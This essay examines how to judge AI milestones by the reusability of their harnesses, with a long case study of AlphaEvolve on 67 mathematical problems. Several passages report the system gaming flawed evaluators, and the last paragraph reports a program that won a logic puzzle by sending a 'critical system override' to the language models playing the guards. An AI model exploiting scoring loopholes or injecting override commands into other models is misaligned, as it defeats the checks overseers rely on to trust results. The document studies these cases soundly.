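# Bespoke and reusable harnesses: how to judge the generality of an AI milestone

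## What a harness is and why its reuse might matter

A harness is the software around an AI model that prompts the model, gives it tools, stores its notes, runs it in a loop and checks its output. Systems that repair software, play unfamiliar games or improve on known mathematical constructions usually consist of a model working inside a harness. A new result from such a system is a milestone if it leads observers to revise their beliefs about AI progress. Some harnesses serve only one problem, while others run unchanged on many. Judging whether a milestone reveals general ability, or only good engineering for one problem, requires knowing which kind of harness the system used.

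### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model on its own receives text, and often images, and produces more text. It cannot run a program or open a file. Suppose a user asks for a short program that averages a list of numbers. The model writes one, and the harness saves it to a file and runs it on a few test lists. The program crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. The harness copies the error message into the model's next input, along with the request and the first attempt. The model writes a second version that checks for an empty list. The harness reruns the tests, they all pass, and the loop stops.

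The model produced text twice in this example, and ordinary code did the rest. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a guide to OpenAI's programming agent, describes the same division, in which the model reasons at each step and the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop is over. One request to fix a bug may take the agent through several files, a failing test, an edit, a second test run and a formatting error before the loop ends. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic that connects the user, the model and the tools.

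An agent, in this usage, is the model and the harness together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is one or more models and H is the harness. It divides H into six parts, all of which appear in the small example.

| Part of the harness | Its job | In the averaging example |
|---|---|---|
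| Observation interface | Turns events outside the model into input the model can use | Converts the crash into an error message |
| Context manager | Selects what enters the model's input, and in what form | Combines the request, the first attempt and the error |
| Control loop | Schedules steps, retries and stopping | Calls the model again after the crash |
| Action interface | Turns the model's output into operations | Saves and runs the program |
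| State store | Keeps files, notes and history | Holds the first attempt |
| Verification and governance layer | Tests results and enforces limits | Runs the test lists |

The terminology is not settled. Many engineers call a harness a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question one of its writers had posted about what people mean by the two words. Anthropic treats them as synonyms, but it distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which supplies test tasks, records the steps and grades the outcome. The two overlap when, for example, a benchmark's software also determines what the model remembers from one move to the next, which is part of an agent harness's role.

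### Why the presence of a harness settles nothing

Every agent result depends on a harness as well as a model. Crediting the harness instead of the model is a common way to play down a milestone, but it fails as a general rule because the same discount would apply to every result. That would leave the order of results unchanged, so it would not help an observer tell a strong result from a weak one. Anthropic likewise describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model working together.

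A test described as having no harness may still control what a model can remember. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games and announced that its official leaderboard would use no harness. The foundation would give models no tools and start them all with the same brief instruction. But that instruction ends with the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." This is a rule about memory, because what the model writes in its reply stays available, while anything it worked out without writing it there may not.

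OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company found when it examined the test software after one of its models had scored poorly. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and short notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own model, and its preferred settings are those of its own products. Even so, a sparse harness is a set of choices about what the model sees and remembers, just as an elaborate one is. By September, ARC Prize was calling its minimal setup the "Standard harness" and reporting its results beside those from a second harness that uses the model provider's own memory features (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on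 ARC-AGI-3*).

Another difficulty with treating the harness as separate from the model is that the boundary between them moves. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Outsiders first wrapped this technique around models, and OpenAI later sold it as part of its model o1. The foundation expects the most general ideas from harness research to become part of models too. Guo and colleagues likewise write that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into models. An observer who discounted anything outside the model would therefore have marked down chain-of-thought at first and given it full credit later, though it did much the same thing in both cases.

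Harnesses still matter. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a software-repair system whose designers substantially improved its results by changing the interface between the model and the computer while keeping the model fixed. If a harness can change a score that much, an observer needs to know what kind of harness was used.

### From bespoke to reusable

A bespoke harness has code, prompts or tools designed for one problem or benchmark. A reusable harness runs on many different problems without changes to its own code. Most harnesses lie somewhere between these extremes. A script with hints for a single puzzle is at the bespoke end. A system that repairs any software repository is specialized for programming but reusable across repositories. A harness near the reusable end offers a few broad tools, such as a command line and a web browser, and leaves the rest to the model.

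Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used both reusable and bespoke harnesses in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service, treating the model, the harness and the benchmark as separate variables. They used one "generalist" harness, with general-purpose tools, on three quite different benchmarks, which involved reproducing the computations in research papers, repairing software and handling airline customers. For the airline benchmark, they also used a harness with worked examples for that task. When they inspected the logs, they found a data leak in this second harness and discarded its results. One leak doesn't show that all bespoke harnesses are flawed, but worked examples can easily give the model information about the test.

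"Reusable" can also have three meanings, and a developer who uses the word in an announcement may intend only one of them.

The definition above refers to reuse across problems, where people apply the same harness to a new task without rewriting it. This kind of reuse bears most directly on generality, although people may still need to provide new input for each task. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for instance, keeps its search loop from one mathematical problem to the next, but people supply new scoring code.

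A harness is reusable across models if an engineer can swap one model for another. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that OpenAI's command-line programming agent can work with other makers' models if they use a compatible interface. Many harnesses lack this property. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often contain code written only for particular models, and had to modify the agents to compare models fairly. Only two of their nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of their models in the same harness. An observer can learn what the model contributes by swapping models. If a weak model does nearly as well as a strong one in the same harness, the harness or the task probably explains most of the result.

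Other people can reuse a harness only if they can obtain it and run it. OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line agent. Kapoor and colleagues require only a single function from entrants to their leaderboard, which takes a task as input and returns the responses. Outside use is a check on the other claims, since a harness that works only when its designers are present may depend on adjustments they never wrote down.

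A harness can be reusable in one way but not in others. A harness built for a single benchmark is still bespoke, even if it accepts any model and anyone can download it for free. A company's internal harness may handle hundreds of problems but use only one model and have no outside users. Reuse across problems is the kind that matters for judging general ability, and reuse across models and users helps observers check it.

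### Skill that the designer brings

Observers usually value an AI milestone as evidence about tasks that nobody has tried yet, such as the next game, the next theorem, or an unrelated job. Few people need the solution to a particular puzzle game.

How strongly a success suggests general ability depends on how likely a narrow system was to succeed too, and a harness can raise that likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally able system would reach a certain milestone nine times in ten. If a narrow system with a harness built for that milestone would reach it eight times in ten, success hardly favours either explanation. If a narrow system with a harness that predates the problem would reach it only one time in ten, success favours general ability by nine to one.

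The standard account of how this happens comes from "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can raise it as far as desired by adding training data or building in prior knowledge. A program that plays one game superbly may owe its skill to millions of practice games or to rules that an expert wrote by hand, and either way its play doesn't show how it would do at a different game. ARC Prize still gives this argument as a reason for building its benchmarks.

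Chollet's alternative was to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his measure is an average, over the tasks within some chosen scope, of the ratio

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system contains before it encounters the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much of the solution was missing from the learning material. Two systems with equal skill can therefore differ greatly in intelligence, and the one that started with more help scores lower. If the harness counts as part of the system, a page of hints in it adds to the priors and lowers the score.

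*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the loose everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for judging milestones, because help from the designer makes a success less informative about other tasks, however intelligence is defined.

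Chollet also distinguished two ways of counting a situation as new. In system-centric generalisation, a situation is new if the system has not met it before. Developer-aware generalisation also requires that the developer has not met it. For example, a model may never have seen a certain puzzle, but the author of its harness may have solved it and written "try the corners first" into the prompt. The puzzle is then new by the system-centric count but not by the developer-aware count, because the harness gives the model the benefit of its author's experience. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the developer-aware count for its official scores and aims to report only systems that nobody prepared specially for the benchmark.

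Outsiders can rarely observe what a developer knew, and nobody can calculate Chollet's ratio exactly because it depends on a measure of complexity that no program can compute in general. Reuse is easier to observe. Code that stays the same across many dissimilar problems has less room for knowledge specific to any one of them, and a harness finished before a problem was chosen cannot contain anything its developer learned from studying that problem.

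This argument supports a proposal that the weight of a milestone as evidence of general ability should depend on how much its harness is reused, not just on whether it has one. Judging by reuse could still overstate or understate the model's generality. A harness might run unchanged on fifty problems because it contains fifty recipes, or because people put the decisive idea into the input for each problem. And a harness built for a single problem might only convert an odd file format, in which case the model did the hard part.

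To test the proposal on an actual milestone, the judge first separates the loop that stays fixed from whatever people supply for each problem, then counts how many different problems the loop has been tried on, including those it failed to solve. The judge also asks what the designers knew about the test. Results for the same model in other harnesses help to show how much the harness contributed. If a model wrote its own harness, the judge has to ask whose knowledge went into it. The judge can say how much weight the reuse deserves only after taking these steps.

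## Separating the fixed loop from what people supply for each problem

The judge first lists what stays the same from one problem to the next (the fixed loop) and what people write or choose for each problem (the per-problem input). AlphaEvolve is a good example because its users tried it on 67 mathematical problems and published much of what they gave it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 67, including those where the system fell short of earlier results. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, and the other two are university mathematicians.

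### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve looks for mathematical objects that score well on some measure, such as a dense packing or a small set with a required property. It does not prove that nothing better exists. Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed circuit of three or four links. A conventional search starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if the score rises, and continues until no small change helps. AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to programs that produce networks:

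1. The system holds a population of programs, which begins with a few simple ones.
2. It selects some of the higher-scoring programs and puts them into the prompt of a language model, Google's Gemini, along with the user's description of the problem and any advice.
3. The model writes altered versions of those programs, which the team calls mutations.
4. The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs each new program and scores the result.
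5. The higher-scoring new programs become the basis for the next round.

Searching among programs helps because many good mathematical objects, even large ones, can be described by short programs. The cycle can also still work when the model makes mistakes. Terence Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, notes that many of the model's mistaken ideas drop out because they score badly, while a few add enough variety to lead the search somewhere new.

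A model call is slow and expensive, but scoring an object often takes little compute. If each program produces only one object, the model's speed limits the whole search. In search mode, each program is therefore itself a search procedure. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds, so one model call can produce a program that checks millions of objects. Each new procedure can start from the best object found so far. Programs that explore broadly may do well at first, and those that make fine adjustments may do well later. The model writes this problem-specific search code itself, so search mode is a small-scale case of a model building its own harness.

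Generalizer mode asks for one program that works for every size n of a problem. The evaluator averages the program's scores across many sizes. The team hoped the model would spot a pattern in the small cases and turn it into a general rule. They used this mode on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt asked for a construction that works on an n × n grid for all n, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found an optimal tiling for all perfect squares, but its results were inconsistent at other sizes, which the scores did not reward.

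The modes belong partly in each column of the inventory. The team had not yet thought of search mode when it tackled its first problem. It asked the model for a mathematical function directly, then had the evaluator test thousands of simple variations on each suggestion. This worked poorly, but it led to search mode, which became the team's standard method for finding individual objects. Search mode belongs with the fixed loop because the team reused it, but the decision to use it on a particular problem is per-problem input.

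### What people add for each problem

Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* gives a good idea of where the per-problem inputs end and the loop begins. For many of the 67 problems, it has notebooks with the prompt, the evaluator's code and the starting program. It does not include the loop, which is the code that runs AlphaEvolve.

Other descriptions of the system show the same division. In Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, one required field holds a problem description of up to 5,000 characters, which the system inserts directly into the model's prompts. *Vibe-Coding Mathematical Discoveries*, Notes by Lex's summary of the first technical report on AlphaEvolve, describes starting code with markers around the parts the model should change.

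| Per-problem input | What people decide | Example from the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Which objects are valid and how to score them | For spheres packed around a central sphere, the total overlap, which has to fall almost to zero |
| Starting program | What the first generation contains | A simple program with marked sections for the model to edit |
| Prompt advice | What to tell the model about likely solutions | A suggestion that the best point sets are nearly symmetrical |
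| Mode | Whether to seek one object or a rule for all sizes | Search mode for a 64 × 64 grid, generalizer mode for sets that should exist for many primes |
| Discretisation | How to represent a continuous object with finitely many numbers | A function represented by a fixed number of flat steps |

Discretisation is necessary because a function can take infinitely many values, while the evaluator can handle only a finite list. How the function is discretised affects both accuracy and speed. Tao reports that the team could often leave this choice to AlphaEvolve, provided that the score allowed cautiously for approximation error. People can therefore hand over to the loop some of the work they do for each problem as they learn what it can handle.

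Users also choose the models, the number of parallel processes, the length of the run and whether to start again with a different prompt. Restarting can hide a good deal of human work from a judge who sees only the final prompt. In one experiment, the team wanted a general rule for overlapping n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve's first rules did worse than Keich's construction, which was already in the literature. The team told it to avoid the type of rule it had first produced, which did not help enough, and then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point. The next programs extended the construction to more values of n but wasted area when n was just above a power of two, so the team revised the prompt again. The loop's code stayed the same throughout, but people read the output, diagnosed its faults and revised the prompt three times.

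### One inequality worked through

Problem 6.2 in the collection, an autocorrelation inequality, shows how the inputs and the loop combine. It concerns functions f that are never negative, and it is enough to consider functions that are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The problem asks for the largest constant C such that, for every such function,

max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ≥ C · (∫ f(x) dx)².

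The integral on the left measures how much f overlaps with a reversed copy of itself after a shift of t. Mathematicians study C because it bears on the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

Any function gives an upper limit on C, since C cannot exceed the ratio of the two sides for that function. If f equals 1 across the whole interval, its integral is 1/2 and the largest overlap is also 1/2. The ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/4, so C is at most 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) lowers the limit to π/2, about 1.5708, which was once conjectured to be the answer. Researchers later used computers to find functions that lowered the limit to 1.50992. A separate argument shows that C is at least 1.28.

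For AlphaEvolve, the task was to find a function with a lower ratio. The team chose search mode, so each program had a fixed time to improve on the best function so far. They restricted the search to step functions, as earlier researchers had done. They also told AlphaEvolve about a Newton-type method from the paper that held the record of 1.50992. This method picks a promising direction in which to change f, then moves the best distance that way. After this hint, AlphaEvolve wrote search programs that used "cubic backtracking", a way of choosing how far to move at each step. The upper limit fell to 1.5032, which closed about 3% of the gap between the old limit and 1.28.

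People therefore supplied the scoring rule, the form of the functions and a good optimisation method. The loop produced new search programs, which found highly irregular functions. Damek Davis later tried several other optimisation methods and could not improve the result. This suggests that the new limit was hard to beat, though it may not have been hard to match.

The strength of the model seems to have mattered less. In separate tests on Problem 6.2, Georgiev and colleagues found that the least expensive way to beat the old limit was to run a cheap model many times, at a total model cost of a few dollars. A good setup and many scored attempts could make up for a weaker model on this problem, but the cheap model did not reach the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem about Nikodym sets.

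On the neighbouring Problem 6.3, by contrast, the loop found a strong optimisation method for itself. This problem also concerns overlaps of a function with itself, but a higher number is better. With step functions and a simple setup, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a function in the direction that improves its score fastest. The AlphaEvolve team responded by running its own experiment for longer. After a few hours AlphaEvolve had also arrived at gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961. It is harder to say how much the Newton-type hint contributed to Problem 6.2, because that would take matched runs with and without it.

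### How much advice can change

The team did make this kind of comparison for Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite version of the plane, a q × q grid where lines wrap around according to the arithmetic of a finite number system. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on some line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

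When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set of size q² − q√q + O(q log q), where the last term grows no faster than a constant times q log q. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). The team then repeated the experiment but added to the prompt that a set of the smaller, known size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of q√q points, and eventually found several different constructions that matched the known size.

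For q = 10,201 (101²), with every constant set to 1 for illustration, the difference is between leaving out about 94,000 points and leaving out about 1,030,000. The hint contained no construction or method. It may have kept the search from stopping at a weaker type of solution, or the formula may have led the model to recall something from the literature. The two runs are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a person could state the target with confidence only because the answer was already known, and would have to guess it on an open problem.

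Advice about method helped AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s such that, for every d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. In a new run, the team advised it to try sequences that were multiplicative or nearly so, meaning that the sign at position nm is the product of the signs at n and m when these have no common factor. It then reached 380 in the same amount of time. The longest strictly multiplicative sequence has length 344, so the one it found could not have been strictly multiplicative. It was still far short of the maximum possible length, 1,160. This fits the team's general observation that AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of a piece of advice while keeping to its gist.

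According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem at hand. They do not quantify this, and the same people ran the experiments and judged the results, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the human share. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports Gómez-Serrano's view that, in many fields where the team's members were not experts, they took a day or two to get results comparable to a few months of an expert's work. Both claims can be true, since a non-expert may do well with the system and an expert may do better, so anyone judging a result needs to know which of them wrote the prompt. Experience with the tool also matters. The team got better at prompting as it went along, and it found that encouraging phrases such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though it could not explain why.

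AlphaEvolve produced some results without human hints. For example, it raised a lower bound from about 1.0598 to 1.1219 in a problem that compares the sums and differences of a set of whole numbers. In another case, its users asked it to confirm what they thought was the full answer to a question about the roots of polynomials. Its output pointed to a slightly larger range of possibilities, and they traced the discrepancy to a condition they had overlooked.

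The team sometimes used the prompt to withhold information instead. When a problem was famous, the model often identified it and proposed the textbook solution within one or two rounds, which reflected its training more than the loop's ability to discover solutions. For an experiment related to the prime number theorem, the team therefore asked AlphaEvolve to maximise a hidden score and told it only that the score had something to do with number theory. It still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for such problems, as important, so a list of only what people typed would leave out what the model brought from training. Its final score was 0.938, below the roughly 0.993 that mathematicians had reached by the same general method.

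### Evaluators that rewarded the wrong thing

An evaluator can contain mistakes, and a strong search tends to find them. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To look for a counterexample, the team wrote an evaluator that accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. Tao recounts that AlphaEvolve put many of the points so close together that the evaluator counted their distances as equal. The team then revised the score to fix the overall size of the polygon and divide the error by the square of the shortest side, which penalized crowded points. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none in which every vertex had four.

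In another experiment, the task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for each density of links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. The true boundary curves so that a straight line between two achievable points can pass through combinations that no network achieves. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit this, and the measured area was smaller than the theoretical minimum. The team recognised the error because the correct answer had already been proved. If the problem had been open, the same score could have passed for a record until somebody examined the construction.

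The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. A program that checks the shape only at separate moments may miss a collision with the wall between those moments. The team therefore designed a conservative score that counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known best area of about 2.2195. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier candidates. Because 1.81 is a rigorous lower bound, this result is much more credible than a high score from a looser evaluator would have been.

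Repairs to an evaluator are per-problem input, but some matter more than others for judging generality. The polygon repair and the conservative sofa score made the evaluator match the stated problem more closely and revealed little about how to solve it. Other choices guide the search. For example, when looking for seven equal cylinders that all touch one another, the team scored each arrangement by the distances between cylinders rather than by the number of touching pairs. The score therefore improved as two cylinders came closer, even before they touched, which made the search faster and more successful. This is a common optimisation technique and hardly amounts to solving the problem, but it is still help from a person.

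An evaluator can also contain serious mathematics. One problem in the collection concerns arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers, which no program can test directly. Earlier mathematicians had proved an inequality that turns any suitable finite set into a valid bound, and the team had AlphaEvolve maximise the quantity in that inequality. The loop found a set that raised the bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584, but the search was possible only because people had already reduced an infinite problem to a finite one.

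### What one more problem costs

Georgiev and colleagues write that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. They expect that a conventional setup, without prior knowledge or code, would typically take significantly longer. For the ring loading problem, which comes from communication network design, they estimate that their own work took hours instead of weeks. Quanta Magazine reports that the team took on a new problem every day or two for a few months. Tao says one reason for this pace is that the team could adapt many prompts and evaluators to similar problems. For example, after working on Problem 6.2, the team used the same setup on two variants in which the function may take negative values. A quick experiment improved both records, one of them from 1.4993 to 1.4688.

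The people who did the work reported these figures, and the comparison with conventional methods is mostly what they expected rather than measured. The average also covers very different cases. A packing problem may need only small changes to an existing evaluator, while the three-dimensional sofa needed a careful new one. The setup time may or may not include repairs and further rounds of prompting. Tao says that designing an evaluator without loopholes takes non-trivial human effort. Goran Žužić suggested the ring loading problem and also provided its scoring code, so a full count would include his time.

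With these caveats, a simple formula shows what reuse saves. Let F be the human effort needed to build the loop once, n the number of problems on which people use it, and m the marginal human effort, the work needed to apply it to one more problem. The average human effort per problem is

F/n + m.

If a bespoke system takes B hours for each problem, the reusable one takes fewer hours per problem on average once n is greater than F/(B − m). As an invented example, suppose the loop took 4,000 hours to build, each problem adds 4 hours, and a bespoke build takes 480 hours. After eight problems, the reusable loop averages 504 hours per problem. The average first falls below 480 with the ninth problem, when it reaches about 448, and after 67 problems it is about 64 hours.

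The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of m. If repairs, reruns and expert advice brought m to 400 hours in the same example, the loop would not save work until the 51st problem. A developer who wants to show that a harness is reusable should therefore record all the human work on each problem, including work on failed attempts. F should include methods, such as search mode, that the team developed during the project and then kept.

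Low marginal effort is some evidence of generality, because a person who spends two hours on a problem has little time to solve it by hand. But a decisive hint can take a minute to type, so hours can understate how much a person helped. A reader of Tao's post asked how many words the team had supplied across the 67 problems, to track human steering over time. A word count has the same weakness, since the hint in the Nikodym experiment was a single formula.

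### When the inputs carry the insight

The inventory can mislead if the judge examines only the loop and not what people supplied for each problem. If people supplied the main idea each time, the results show that the loop can develop many people's ideas. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence about whether the loop can find such ideas itself.

The problem of difference bases comes close to this. It asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. One measure of efficiency is the square of the set's size divided by n, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 without expert advice. The team then gave it working code for Singer difference sets, an established construction, and it reached 2.6390. The loop contributed to this result, since the new value beat the old record by a substantial margin, but it had failed until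 people chose the right family of constructions and wrote it into the input. The loop was equally reusable in both runs, so reusability alone cannot explain why only the second succeeded.

When the hint is looser, more of the result is due to the loop. Another problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not found such a set in many months of trying. The team told AlphaEvolve that the best set was probably close to fourfold symmetric, perhaps slightly off centre, with most of its points near the edge. After a few days, AlphaEvolve found a set of 112. The advice, which came from studying earlier solutions, narrowed the search considerably but did not specify which points to choose.

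For each input, the judge can ask whether someone who understood the question but had no idea of the answer could have written it. An evaluator that only checks the definition usually passes this test, but Singer's construction does not. When this is unclear, the best evidence is a second run without the input. The team did something similar for a problem about splitting factorials into large factors. It ran AlphaEvolve with no hints, with an existing program that it could call but not alter, and with the same program open to modification. For large cases, the existing program helped, but the freedom to modify it made little difference. AlphaEvolve called the program once to get a good starting point, then used its own methods for the rest of the search.

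Outsiders can read the published prompts and evaluators for many of the 67 problems and judge what people contributed. To repeat a run without a hint, they would also need access to AlphaEvolve. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve follow a similar design, but if a run without the hint failed there, the cause could be the different loop or model rather than the missing hint.

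## Counting how many different problems the loop handles

After identifying which parts of a system stay fixed, the judge counts the problems people have run it on, including those where it failed. AlphaEvolve's mathematical collection contains 67 problems. How well that count indicates generality depends on how the team chose the problems and how much the problems differ from one another.

### How the team chose and reported the problems

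Georgiev and colleagues took solved and unsolved problems from the mathematical literature. Most are about how large or small some quantity can be. The team did not choose them at random. Joaquim Ortega-Cerdà, a mathematician, suggested two problems about spheres, and the problem of difference bases came from a literature-search tool built on Gemini. Others, such as packing 11 or 12 hexagons into a larger one, had already appeared in AlphaEvolve's first white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Before publishing the larger collection, the team already knew that the loop did well on these problems.

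Two of the 67 problems, the last two in Google DeepMind's repository, did not come from the literature. The team calls them "somewhat artificial" exercises. One is a game of guessing a hidden function, and the other is a logic puzzle about guards and doors. A strict count of mathematical problems would therefore be 65.

The collection is still much better evidence than a selection of highlights, because Georgiev and colleagues set out to share their results on every problem they tried, including failures and problems they attempted only briefly. Outsiders cannot confirm that nothing is missing, but the paper contains results that a promotional list would leave out. On the first problem the team tackled, for example, AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores by repeatedly proposing highly irregular functions that exploited the scoring code's numerical integration method. The team reports no valid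 improvement on that problem and attributes this to its own inexperience.

### What happened on the 67 problems

According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution "in a small way" for 23 of the 67 problems, matched earlier work on 36, and fell short on the remaining 8. In *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems*, Wagner announced that the team had documented all its successes and failures. The number of improvements in the headline was about 20.

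The paper reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several, but its text gives no overall count. Counting the entries one by one gives 22 clear improvements and three more that depend on how improvement is defined. In one, AlphaEvolve beat a benchmark program for splitting factorials into large factors, but other researchers later computed the exact answers, which were often better. In another, it beat older figures for a bound on sphere packing in high dimensions, but the team did not consider the result a new state of the art. In the third, it corrected the team's guess about the roots of polynomials. So 23 is a fair figure, and "about 20" is a loose one.

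The clear shortfalls include these:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve's best | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty principle, on how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative (lower is better) | 0.3216 | 0.3102 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, on local averages of a function (higher is better) | about 1.533, with hints | 1.5675, the exact answer |
| "Beat the average" game, on the chance that three random draws add up to less than twice a fourth (higher is better) | 0.389 | 0.4007 |
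| Sets of whole numbers with many more differences than sums (higher is better) | about 1.21 | 1.2716 |
| Sequences of +1s and −1s with small running totals (longer is better) | 380 | 1,160 |

Some of these failures are respectable. In the "beat the average" game, AlphaEvolve reached 0.389 in a few hours without expert hints. That would have been a record not long before, when the best known value had been 0.367 for about six months, but Pierre Bellec and Tobias Fritz had since reached 0.4007.

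The 36 matches are harder to interpret because they cover several different outcomes. Some are the famous problems for which the model proposed the textbook solution almost at once, so we learn little about search from them. One example is the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits how large a function's Fourier transform can be.

Mathematicians already knew the exact answer to at least ten of the 67 problems, including the moving sofa and the stacking of blocks over the edge of a table, so nobody could have done better than match it. These problems should not count against the loop if the judge wants to know how often it improves records that might be improvable. Leaving them out raises the rate from 23 in 67 (34%) to at least 23 in 57 (40%).

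A problem counted as "improved" can also include many attempts. For the packing problems, the team tried dozens of combinations of shape and number. For cubes packed into a larger cube, there are 12 numbers below 34 for which the best known arrangement is not a simple grid. AlphaEvolve beat the record for 11 cubes and matched it for 9, 10 and 12, and the paper reports no match for the other eight. The problem still counts as one improvement. The kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, counts as improved because AlphaEvolve raised the total from 592 to 593 in dimension 11. Counting these smaller cases separately would give a rate of improvement lower than 34%.

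### How narrow the breadth is

The problems in the collection come from mathematical analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, but nearly all have the same form, a search for an object that a program can score. Georgiev and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve "is not a general-purpose solver for all types of mathematical problems". They found that it did best when small improvements in an object produced small improvements in its score, and sometimes struggled otherwise.

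This form often covers only half of the original question. In dimension 11, the new arrangement shows that the kissing number is at least 593. The best proven upper limit is 868, and lowering it requires proving something about every possible arrangement. The team had no method for getting strong upper limits from AlphaEvolve. Similarly, it used AlphaEvolve to find the tiling in the Olympiad problem but not for the harder part, proving that no better tiling exists.

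Some questions fit the form badly. Erdős and András Gyárfás asked whether a network in which every point has at least three links must contain a closed circuit whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. The answer is yes or no, so there is no natural quantity to maximise. The team invented a score that fell for each such circuit and looked for a network with none. It tried networks of up to 40 points and found no counterexample.

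The team used AlphaEvolve to try to refute several major conjectures. One was Sendov's conjecture, which holds that if all the roots of a polynomial lie in a disc of radius 1, each root has a critical point of the polynomial within distance 1. Another was Sidorenko's conjecture about how often a small pattern must occur in a large network. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples, though it rediscovered known extreme cases for some of these conjectures. This is weak evidence against the system, since a true conjecture has no counterexample to find. Still, the collection contains no example of the loop settling a question of that importance.

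There is even less evidence on analytic number theory, which studies whole numbers with the methods of calculus. The team describes its work on the prime number theorem as an initial experiment to see whether AlphaEvolve could be useful in that field. The result fell short of earlier work, but this was the run in which the team hid the nature of the problem from the model. One run under that handicap is too little to judge AlphaEvolve's usefulness across the field, and it gives no reason to apply the 34% figure there.

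People can widen the range of problems a loop handles by connecting other systems to it. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into a form a computer can check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand. Counting the three-dimensional proof as an achievement of the AlphaEvolve loop would credit it with the work of Deep Think and AlphaProof.

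The loop also ran on the logic puzzle, which is quite unlike a packing problem. Each program had to question cheap language models that played three guards, then choose a door. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned an average of $83 out of a possible $110 because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. After many rounds of rephrasing, AlphaEvolve reached $110 with a program that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The loop raised the score, as it was built to do, but the final program manipulated the guards instead of solving the puzzle.

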